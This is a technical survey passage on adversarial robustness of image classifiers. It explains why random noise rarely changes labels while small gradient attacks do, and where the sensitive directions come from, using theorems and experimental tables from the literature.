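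They also constructed a task that isolates the effect of dimension. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Images with vertical lines are brighter at every pixel by $0.1/\sqrt d$, and images with horizontal lines are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier can label all of them correctly from their total brightness, without detecting the lines. The shortest attack on it has length 0.1 at every image size, but the noise it withstands grows with $\sqrt d$. At 50 by 50 pixels, noise must be at least 15 times as long as the attack to change 1% of labels.

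### Attacks within a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what they call semi-random noise, which lies between random noise and a full attack. The attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, but only within a subspace spanned by $m$ random directions. With $m = 1$ the attacker can only choose how far to move along a random line, and when $m$ equals the input dimension $d$ the attack is unrestricted.

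The projection argument covers these cases too. The part of the normal $w$ that lies inside the subspace has $m$ perpendicular components, each with an average square of $1/d$, so its squared length averages $m/d$. The attacker's best step follows that part, and it reaches the boundary after a length of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\rho .$$

An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the shortest one, however many pixels the image has. This ratio also becomes more predictable as $m$ grows, because the squared length is a sum over more components. For a single flat boundary and at least 250 dimensions, the squared ratio of the two distances is between 0.8 and 1.3 times $d/m$ with at least 90% probability.

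Real boundaries bend, and Fawzi and colleagues worked out how much bending their result can tolerate. At each point of the boundary, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there and otherwise stays on one side of it, taking whichever side has less room. If $R$ is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, the curvature is $\kappa = 1/R$. Their condition is

$$\kappa\,\rho \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

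where $\zeta$ is close to 1 for large $m$ but much larger for a single random direction. When the condition holds, the distance within the subspace is still proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}\,\rho$, with slightly wider limits than for a flat boundary.

The factor $m/d$ arises because a semi-random perturbation travels a long way almost parallel to the boundary. Over a length $t$, a boundary with radius $R$ deviates from a flat one by about $t^2/(2R)$. If $t = \sqrt{d/m}\,\rho$ and $R = 5\,(d/m)\,\rho$, the deviation is $0.1\rho$, which is small compared with the distance $\rho$ to the boundary. To keep the deviation this small on CIFAR-10, the radius must be about 500 adversarial distances for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, and more than 15,000 for a single random direction.

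The condition applies separately to the boundary between the predicted class and each nearby competitor. It does not cover the sharp corners where two of these boundaries meet. Even a linear classifier with three classes has such corners. The curvature $\kappa$ is very hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted the boundaries in two-dimensional slices of the input space, each containing the shortest perturbation and a random direction. Away from the corners, the boundaries in these slices were nearly straight.

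Their measurements of distance are stronger evidence. They tested LeNet, a small early network for recognising digits, and two larger photograph classifiers, VGG-F and VGG-19. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, both in the whole input space and in a random subspace. They then took the ratio of the subspace length to the whole-space length and divided it by the predicted $\sqrt{d/m}$. A value of 1 means the prediction was exactly right on average.

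| Network and data | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Individual images can be much further from the prediction than these averages. At 1/100 of the dimensions, the standard deviation was 0.06 for VGG-F but 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST, where the subspace had only about 8 dimensions. Both lengths came from a search similar to DeepFool, and if the search overestimated both by the same factor, the test would not detect it because the ratio would not change.

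A restricted attack can also succeed in a subspace that isn't random. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation using only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, a subspace with 1/228 as many dimensions as the input. The perturbed image looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found the same scaling in the success rates of attacks and extended it to other ways of measuring perturbations. For attacks with a size limit $\varepsilon$ within a subspace, success depended on

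$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $p = 2$ stands for Euclidean length and $p = \infty$ for the max norm. For Euclidean length, the exponent is 1/2, which agrees with the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule. For the max norm it is 1, so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs 100 times the limit instead of 10. This is easy to see if the attacker may change only a random 1% of the pixel values. The effect of the attack is the limit times the sum of the absolute slopes, and the sum over 1% of the pixel values is about 1% of the full sum.

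### Purely random noise in a deep network

An attacker limited to 1% of an ImageNet image's dimensions can still combine about 1,500 directions, so the table doesn't show whether the rule holds for a single random direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, tested this with VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, measuring how large noise had to be to change the predicted label in 1.5% of draws. The noise ranged from sparse noise, with most of the change in a few pixel values, to noise that changed every value by a similar amount.

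For every type of noise, their prediction was $\sqrt d$ times the adversarial distance in the matching norm, multiplied by a known factor for that type and a constant of 0.72. They had found the constant by fitting a linear classifier of MNIST digits. The same constant predicted the results for VGG-19 accurately, even though its inputs have nearly 200 times as many dimensions and its scores are far from linear. This is good evidence that VGG-19's boundaries are close to flat along random directions. The prediction only requires the boundary to be approximately flat near each image, staying between two parallel planes within the range of the noise.

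The same rule explains why classifiers tolerate coarse rounding of brightness values. Suppose an attacker can change the label of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by moving every pixel value by a tenth of one brightness level, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rounding errors behave much like random noise, and by the estimate of Franceschi and colleagues, VGG-19 would then tolerate rounding to steps of about 32 levels. That leaves 8 brightness levels per colour, or 3 bits. In a test with 8,000 images, the estimate approximated the coarsest label-preserving rounding well, and most images kept their label when rounded to about 3 bits.

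Another experiment added noise only to nearly white pixels. If the classifier's slopes are unrelated to the positions of those pixels, concentrating the same total noise on fewer pixels should make no difference. Across 30,000 ImageNet images, the noise that changed 15% of labels was mostly between half and twice $\sqrt d\,\rho$, as predicted. Some images with many white pixels required more noise. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are not independent of the directions in which the classifier is sensitive.

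### From errors in noise to the nearest error

For a flat boundary, the calculation also works in reverse, so the error rate under noise reveals the adversarial distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, based their case on this. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ on each input value also has standard deviation $s$ along the normal $w$. The noisy image crosses the boundary when that component exceeds $\rho$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$, the error rate $\mu$ is

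$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\rho}{s}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is $-2.33$, so with $s = 0.1$ the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. This distance doesn't depend on the dimension, but the typical length of the noise grows with it. In three dimensions, the typical length is 0.17, and the nearest error is further away than most noisy points. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the typical length is 5.54, and the nearest error is 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy.

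Ford and colleagues conclude that if a classifier makes mistakes in noise, its adversarial examples need no separate explanation. With a flat boundary, a 1% error rate at $s = 0.1$ is equivalent to the nearest error being at a distance of 0.23. By the same formula, moving the nearest error out to a distance of 1 would require fewer than one mistake in $10^{23}$ draws of this noise, a rate too low for any sampling experiment to confirm.

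Their argument requires real networks to behave roughly like the flat case. They checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained with noise or adversarial examples. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a repeated gradient attack could find. Most results were close to the line given by the formula. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than its performance in noise implied. The attack searched only up to a distance of 1, so they couldn't measure how far away the more distant errors were.

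The formula's estimate for one class can miss a closer error in another class. Adding noise with $s = 0.08$ to a picture of a panda led an ImageNet network to answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack not limited to one class found an error at only 0.024, where the network answered "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with the indri class were flat, the same noise would have produced that answer in 38% of draws.

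The flat picture clearly does not apply to another network that Ford and colleagues studied, an MNIST classifier with adversarial training. It resisted small changes to each pixel, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with $s = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to compare each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes but makes the response far from linear.

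### A bound for boundaries of any shape

Part of the connection between noise and nearby errors survives without any assumption about the boundary. Let $E$ be the set of all points that the classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu$ be the probability that Gaussian noise around an image lands in $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from probability theory, gives a minimum for the probability that a noisy point $x$ lies within a distance $t$ of $E$:

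$$P\big(\mathrm{dist}(x,E)\le t\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{t}{s}\right).$$

The right-hand side reaches one half when $t = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. At least half of the noisy points are then within that distance of an error, so for any $\mu$ below one half,

$$\text{median distance from a noisy point to } E \;\le\; -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The two sides are equal when $E$ is the set of all points beyond a flat boundary. For a given error rate, a flat boundary therefore keeps errors as far as possible from typical noisy points.

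The right-hand side matches the flat-boundary formula, but the distance on the left is measured from a noisy image instead of the clean one. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of some image and wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise with $s = 0.1$ has a length of about 5.54, with a standard deviation of only 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies fall beyond 5.71 and are misclassified. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, within the bound of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, almost 25 times the bound. An error rate in noise therefore implies that noisy images have adversarial examples nearby, but drawing the same conclusion about the clean image requires evidence about the boundary's shape.

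Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the bound by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and taking the median distance to the errors they found. In all five networks, these medians were close to the maximum that the bound allows. Once a network is at this maximum, the median distance can increase only if the network makes fewer mistakes on noisy images.

### One attack against 2,000 random draws

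In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked how likely random sampling is to reveal that an image has an adversarial example nearby. For a flat boundary at distance $\rho$ and noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $D$, they proved that

$$P(\text{label changes}) \;\le\; \frac12\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{D^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

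The proof compares volumes. The boundary cuts a cap off the ball, and the flat face of the cap has radius $\sqrt{D^2-\rho^2}$. The cap fits inside half a ball of that radius. The volume of a $d$-dimensional ball is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so the half ball's volume divided by the original ball's volume equals the right-hand side of the bound.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is about $10^{-192}$ when the noise is twice as long as the adversarial distance, about $3\times10^{-28}$ when it is five times as long, and $10^{-7}$ when it is ten times as long. The bound becomes useless only when the noise is so long that $D/\rho$ approaches $\sqrt d$, the same scale as in the projection argument.

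The exponential decline with dimension requires the adversarial distance to stay fixed as $d$ grows. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial data sets. In the first, the two classes fill overlapping balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart. In 10,000 dimensions, a flat boundary midway between the centres classifies almost every point correctly. Yet almost every point is only about 0.05 from it, because in high dimensions a ball's volume is concentrated near any flat slice through its centre. Even a flat boundary can therefore be accurate and stable under noise but vulnerable to small attacks.

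In the second data set, the classes fill the two halves of a single ball, with no gap between them. Typical points then lie about $1/\sqrt d$ from the boundary, so the adversarial distance shrinks as the dimension grows. The share of labels that noise of a fixed length changes does not fall to zero. With a gap between the halves, that share again falls exponentially with dimension. So a classifier with a small but fixed gap around its data can look safer under random tests as the dimension increases, without becoming harder to attack.

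Sutton and colleagues split three smaller data sets into two-class tasks and trained a network for each. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks. They attacked images by moving them in a straight line along the loss gradient computed at the original image, and recorded the shortest of 256 step lengths that changed the predicted label. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of that length and counted the image as flipped if at least one changed the label.

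| Test images | Open to attack | Flipped at 2 times the attack length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

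The last three columns give shares of the images open to attack. For the first three data sets, each figure is a median over a set of two-class tasks, and results differ considerably between tasks. Across all 45 CIFAR-10 tasks, the share flipped at ten times the attack length ranged from 4.73% for deer and horses to 58.79% for dogs and trucks. Each share is an average over images but uses the most damaging of 2,000 draws for each image, so it is much higher than the chance that a single draw changes a label.

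### Why noise did more damage than the theorem allows

In the table, noise is far less effective than an attack of the same length, but it changes predictions far more often than the theorem allows. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the adversarial distance, the theorem bounds the chance of a flip at one in ten million per draw. With 2,000 draws per image, at most 0.02% of images should flip, but 40.57% did. That requires an average chance of at least 1 in 3,800 per draw, more than 2,000 times the bound. For ImageNet the bound at ten times the distance is below $10^{-300}$, yet 2.5% of the vulnerable images flipped for ResNet50. The theorem is correct, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in these experiments. Either the boundaries are not flat, or the recorded attack lengths are not the true adversarial distances.

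For some images, the attack certainly overestimated the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also sampled noise no longer than the recorded attack, and in the task with birds and cats, this noise changed the label of 0.26% of the vulnerable test images. That would have been impossible if the attack had found the true minimum. Such overestimates are likely because the attack tried only one direction, the gradient at the original image, which need not point to the nearest part of a curved boundary. The step lengths were also about 0.02 apart, so an image 0.001 from the boundary could have a recorded distance 20 times too large.

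If the boundary is flat, we can calculate how much the recorded distances would have to overestimate the true ones. In 3,072 dimensions, noise 17 times as long as the true adversarial distance changes the label about once in 2,000 draws. For an image that flips at ten times the recorded distance, the recorded distance would therefore typically be about 1.7 times the true one. The factor would be about 3.4 for images that flip at five times the recorded distance, and about 8 for the few that flip at twice the distance. Overestimates of this size are plausible for a one-direction attack, since the one-step attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also missed many errors that their 20-step attack found.

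Two images from the aeroplane-and-cat task fit this explanation. For a cat, the recorded attack length was 1.94, and noise ten times as long changed the label in 83 of 2,000 draws. By the flat-boundary formula, that rate implies a true distance of about 0.6. For an aeroplane with a recorded length of 0.39, the label changed in 4 draws, which implies a distance of about 0.2. In both cases, the data would fit a flat boundary if the recorded attack was about two or three times as long as the shortest possible one.

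Curved boundaries could produce the same excess of label changes if they bent around the image. Slight bending would be enough because the noise moves the image so far. At ten times the adversarial distance, an average radius of curvature of about 130 adversarial distances would bring the boundary close enough to explain the CIFAR-10 result. However, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of normally trained networks tend to bend away from nearby images on average, which would make random noise change fewer labels than it would with a flat boundary. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they studied different networks and the curvature at the nearest boundary point may not persist ten times further out.

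Another possibility is that many separate pieces of boundary surround the image. Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. If the boundaries with the nine competing classes were all flat, an exact search would find no more than nine directions. They found 50, at slowly increasing distances. The flat-boundary model is therefore incomplete, but these extra directions can't account for the CIFAR-10 figures on their own. A flat piece at the adversarial distance or beyond adds at most about one in 70 million to the chance that a random draw changes the label, so more than 15,000 pieces would be needed.

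Overestimated distances are therefore the best-supported explanation, though probably not the only one. Sutton and colleagues' experiments show that a network can pass thousands of random tests at an image where a single gradient step finds an error much closer by. They do not establish how fast the chance of a label change falls with dimension in real networks. Measuring that would require stronger attacks, to estimate the adversarial distance more accurately, and the share of random draws that change the label at each image.

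## Where the few sensitive directions come from

High dimension explains why random noise rarely lines up with a steep direction, but not why the slope in that direction is steep enough for an attack much smaller than the input to succeed. If a CIFAR-10 classifier had a flat decision boundary at a distance of half the image's norm, it would still tolerate random noise about 55 times as long as the shortest attack, but no small attack would exist.

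Consider a classifier with two classes and one output $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output. If the slope stays about the same on the way to the boundary, then

$$\frac{\rho}{\|x\|} \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\|g\|\,\|x\|}.$$

An attack can be small when the slope times the input length is much larger than the output. Researchers have traced this imbalance to random initial weights, input dimensions unused in the training data, features that predict the label but are easily disturbed, and layers that amplify a few directions much more than the rest.

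### Random weights

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the right-hand side is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. If the weights are random, this value is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is enough to flip the sign of $f(x)$. A CIFAR-10 image with brightness values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so the perturbation needs a length of about 0.5.

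A random deep network behaves in much the same way. In 2021, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved this for fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights. Their networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any fixed nonzero input, with probability at least $1-p$, one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, and its length satisfies

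$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|} \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{d}} .$$

The constant $c$ depends only on the number of layers. The theorem also requires that no layer be extremely narrow compared with the widest one.

The proof first shows that the cosine is again about $1/\sqrt d$, because a ReLU network without bias terms satisfies $f(x) = g\cdot x$ exactly and random weights give the gradient a random direction. The harder part is to show that the gradient hardly changes during the step. Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer, each of which depends on the units that the step switches on or off. A short step switches few units because few are close enough to zero.

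The constant $c$ grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a deep network with realistic inputs. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows as a power of $d$ can give almost the same output for every input. The gradient of such a network still has a random direction, but a step along it could flip the output only if the slope changed along the way.

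Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, took longer to analyse. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. The length does not grow with the image, so it shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ relative to an input whose values are mostly well away from zero. No attack on a random linear function can do substantially better.

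Their argument shows what a successful attack requires. Suppose that the output is at most $a$ in size, the gradient has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient downhill for that distance lowers a positive output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a ,$$

which makes it negative. Daniely and Mehalel get the minimum slope from an average-case quantity, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the convolutional layers, which they bound through the response to random perturbations. Their theorem needs a constant number of layers, a limit on how much the layers widen, and a smooth activation function. Smooth variants of ReLU qualify but ReLU itself does not, although they expect the result to extend to it.

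These theorems fix the input's length relative to the slope. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied how sensitivity changes as the number of pixel values, $d$, grows. With the usual initial weights, each score's slope with respect to a single pixel value shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. The Euclidean length of the score's gradient therefore doesn't depend on $d$, but the sum of the absolute slopes grows as $\sqrt d$, and so does the effect of an attack that can change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to $d$ because they did not account for the weights shrinking as $d$ grows. The $\sqrt d$ result covers most feedforward designs, but not residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

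Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether this holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained similar networks at each size. The enlarged images contain no new information, and accuracy stayed the same. Yet the average sum of absolute slopes on test images grew as $\sqrt d$, or about eightfold from the smallest size to the largest, and the networks became more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

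In a separate experiment, CIFAR-10 networks of one design were trained by several methods, including gradient penalties and adversarial training. The average gradient norm predicted the share of images vulnerable to attack almost regardless of the training method. Both quantities are averages over images, based on the worst direction at each image. The result supports the claim that large gradients cause much of the vulnerability, but it doesn't show where the large gradients come from.

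As training continued, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap between the two also grew as $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training data, networks tend to return to the slopes set by their initial weights.

### Directions that the data never use

In one simple case, training cannot change part of the initial slope. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie in a linear subspace, leaving $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions unused. The network sums $m$ ReLU units with weight vectors $w_i$ and fixed output weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. Each gradient step changes $w_i$ by a weighted sum of training inputs, which lies in the subspace, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value.

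These leftover parts add up to a slope. If $k$ of the $m$ units are active at an input, the perpendicular part of the gradient, $g_\perp$, almost always satisfies

$$\|g_\perp\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}}$$

when $\ell$ is large. With half the units active and 90% of the dimensions unused, the minimum is 0.47. Moving in these directions takes the input no closer to any example of the other class, so a change of label there is always an error.

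A steep slope doesn't guarantee a change of label, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that changes it. Its direction is a signed sum of the leftover parts of all the weight vectors. The same direction or its opposite works for every input in the subspace, though the length needed varies. However, the proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, which is so restrictive that it allows at most eight hidden units for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the proof technique.

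The length of the perturbation also depends on how far training has raised the output. The logistic loss they use is already down to 0.007 at an output of 5, so training does little to raise the output further. With an output of 5 and a slope of 0.5, the boundary would be about 10 away. That is short compared with a CIFAR-sized input, which has a length of about 55 if its values have a typical size of 1, but it is not tiny. Leftover slopes alone may therefore be too gentle to explain the smallest attacks on trained image classifiers.

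If leftover weights cause sensitivity, making them smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues tested this in three-layer networks by reducing the initial weights of the first layer. They used two data sets: random points from a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights increased the adversarial distance for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data, but had almost no effect on the distance for attacks confined to the data's subspace. Leftover weights therefore accounted for some of the sensitivity in these networks, but the sensitivity within the subspace had another source.

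Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, should also remove these slopes. After $T$ steps with step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, it has multiplied the leftover weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, this factor is about 0.02 after 80,000 steps. Networks trained with weight decay can still be vulnerable, which is hard to explain with leftover weights alone.

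Real images also don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions contain 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 contain 95%. The other 2,856 directions each have little variance, but not zero, so training can slowly change the weights along them. The theory doesn't establish how much slope remains there, or what happens when the data follow a curved surface. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) extends the analysis of two-layer networks by relating the attack strength to the number of unused dimensions. More unused dimensions make the network more vulnerable without reducing its test accuracy.

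### Directions that training prefers

Training can also create sensitivity within the space that the data occupy. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for data in $k$ well-separated clusters. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each class has many clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

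An accurate and robust network for these data is easy to build with one ReLU unit per cluster, each with weight vector $4\mu_j/d$ and bias $-2$. A unit's pre-activation is $4-2=2$ at the centre of its own cluster and about $-2$ at every other centre, where the unit is off. Only one unit is active near each input, so the slope is just $4/\sqrt d$.

A linear classifier can also separate the classes by using all the clusters at once. Let $y_j$ be 1 or $-1$ according to the class of cluster $j$, and take

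$$w = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^k y_j\mu_j, \qquad \|w\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} .$$

The linear classifier's output at a cluster centre is about 1 or $-1$, so a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ along $w$ changes the class. With 100 small, exactly perpendicular clusters in 3,072 dimensions, each centre has length 55 and the perturbation has length 5.5, compared with about 28 for the network with one unit per cluster. The linear classifier is less robust because an attacker can move the input along every cluster's direction at once, and each movement lowers the output a little.

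Frei and colleagues proved that a trained two-layer ReLU network has the same weakness. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps) moves towards a network that satisfies the conditions for a large margin with small weights. Every such network classifies new examples well, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ along $w$ changes nearly all its predictions. The same direction works for all these networks, whatever their width and initial weights. Other networks are accurate and more robust on the same data, so in this setting the vulnerability comes from the training method, not from a lack of separation in the data.

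The activation function can also determine whether the solutions that training tends to find are robust. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with a polynomial version and proved that gradient flow then finds a robust network on this kind of data. Both results concern shallow networks and idealised clusters, so neither establishes how large the effect is in an image classifier.

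### Features that predict the label

In the cluster example, the fragile direction is useful because measuring an input along $w$ is enough to classify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real images contain many such features, which help to predict the label even though a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using them.

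They tested this with deliberately mislabelled images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, used a trained network to find a small perturbation that made the network predict that class, and gave the perturbed image that class as its label. To a person, the labels all look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

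The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the target classes were random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed wrong target, such as the next class in the list. Guessing gives 10%. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful. The fixed targets make a harder test because the visible content of each training image is then consistently paired with a wrong label, so a network that relied on that content would do worse than chance.

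The replies narrowed the conclusion. Goh (2019) found that the perturbations with random targets also carried some robust information about the target class, so part of the 63.3% may not come from fragile features. The experiment with fixed targets largely avoids this objection. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A network trained on mislabelled images with those perturbations did not work on ordinary images. So some adversarial perturbations contain features that generalise and others do not. The experiments do not show how much of a typical network's steepest slope comes from each kind.

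### Concentrated singular values

Another explanation concerns how a layer distributes its strength, since a weight matrix with a fixed Frobenius norm has a larger spectral norm when fewer singular values share it. Compression encourages this kind of concentration. Engineers make networks smaller by removing units or by replacing weight matrices with ones of lower rank, and this works best when a few units or singular values dominate. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, bounded the spectral norm of an $h \times h$ weight matrix whose $k$ largest singular values dominate:

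$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of the sum of singular values outside the top $k$, and $\beta$ measures how unequal the top $k$ are. The bound separates concentration from overall scale, but it can be very loose. For a matrix with 400 singular values, of which four are equal and the rest are zero, it limits the spectral norm to five times the Frobenius norm, while the true value is half the Frobenius norm. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. When the rank of the layers was varied in a network with two hidden layers, a robustness estimate built from such bounds had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured rise in loss under attack.

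Barsbey and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a hidden layer of 400 units and penalized the sum of that layer's singular values. They reset the layer's Frobenius norm to the same value at every step, to separate the effect of concentrating the singular values from the effect of their overall scale. As the penalty concentrated the singular values, accuracy under attack fell sharply, the attacks aligned more with the dominant directions, and the hidden representation changed more relative to its original size. In larger image networks, vulnerability also increased with compressibility. Adversarial training made these networks more robust, but the more compressible ones were still more vulnerable.

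A layer's dominant direction matters only if later layers respond to it. If the next layer were random, the average squared slope after it would depend on the first layer's Frobenius norm, not on how concentrated that layer is in a few directions. The bound for a whole network therefore includes terms for the alignment between successive layers. Training can produce this alignment because it requires the dominant directions to carry information about the label.

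If this explanation is right, perturbations that work on many images should become more effective when a few directions dominate the layers, but not when all the weights grow. Barsbey and colleagues tested both changes in fully connected networks. Increasing the Frobenius norm made the networks more vulnerable to perturbations computed for individual images. Concentrating the weights in fewer units also made the networks more vulnerable to a single perturbation applied to all images.

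### How few directions trained networks use

When a classifier has ten scores, the linear approximation allows at most ten sensitive directions at an image, so finding only a few is no surprise. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, checked whether real attacks stay within these few directions, using a convolutional MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 99.48%. At each image, they compared the values in each layer before and after the ReLU units and passed the difference back to the input through the weights. This gave seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space.

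An attack using perturbations with up to a tenth of the image's norm then succeeded on 28.01% of images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions reduced the success rate to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. About two thirds of the successful attacks therefore depended on the seven directions, which make up less than 1% of the input dimensions.

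Moving along the seven directions one at a time was far less effective. At the attack's maximum length, it changed the label of only 0.64% of images. Trying several lengths, up to three times that maximum, changed 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random directions. A component within the seven directions seems necessary for many attacks, but the combination of directions also matters, and perhaps so does a component outside them. Johnson and Rim recomputed the directions for every image, so the result doesn't imply that seven directions suffice for the whole data set.

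Universal perturbations are evidence that different images share some sensitive directions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and others found a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks that changed the predictions for 78% to 94% of new images, while changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. They also collected the directions of the shortest attacks on many images and found that most of the variation among them lay in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Random perturbations from the 100 main directions of this subspace changed the predicted labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random perturbations of the same length from the full space.

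The ten-score limit cannot explain this overlap, because it applies to each image separately. The cluster model by Frei and colleagues and the leftover weights studied by Melamed and colleagues predict shared directions. Concentrated layers would also produce them, as long as the network passes the layers' dominant directions on to the output.

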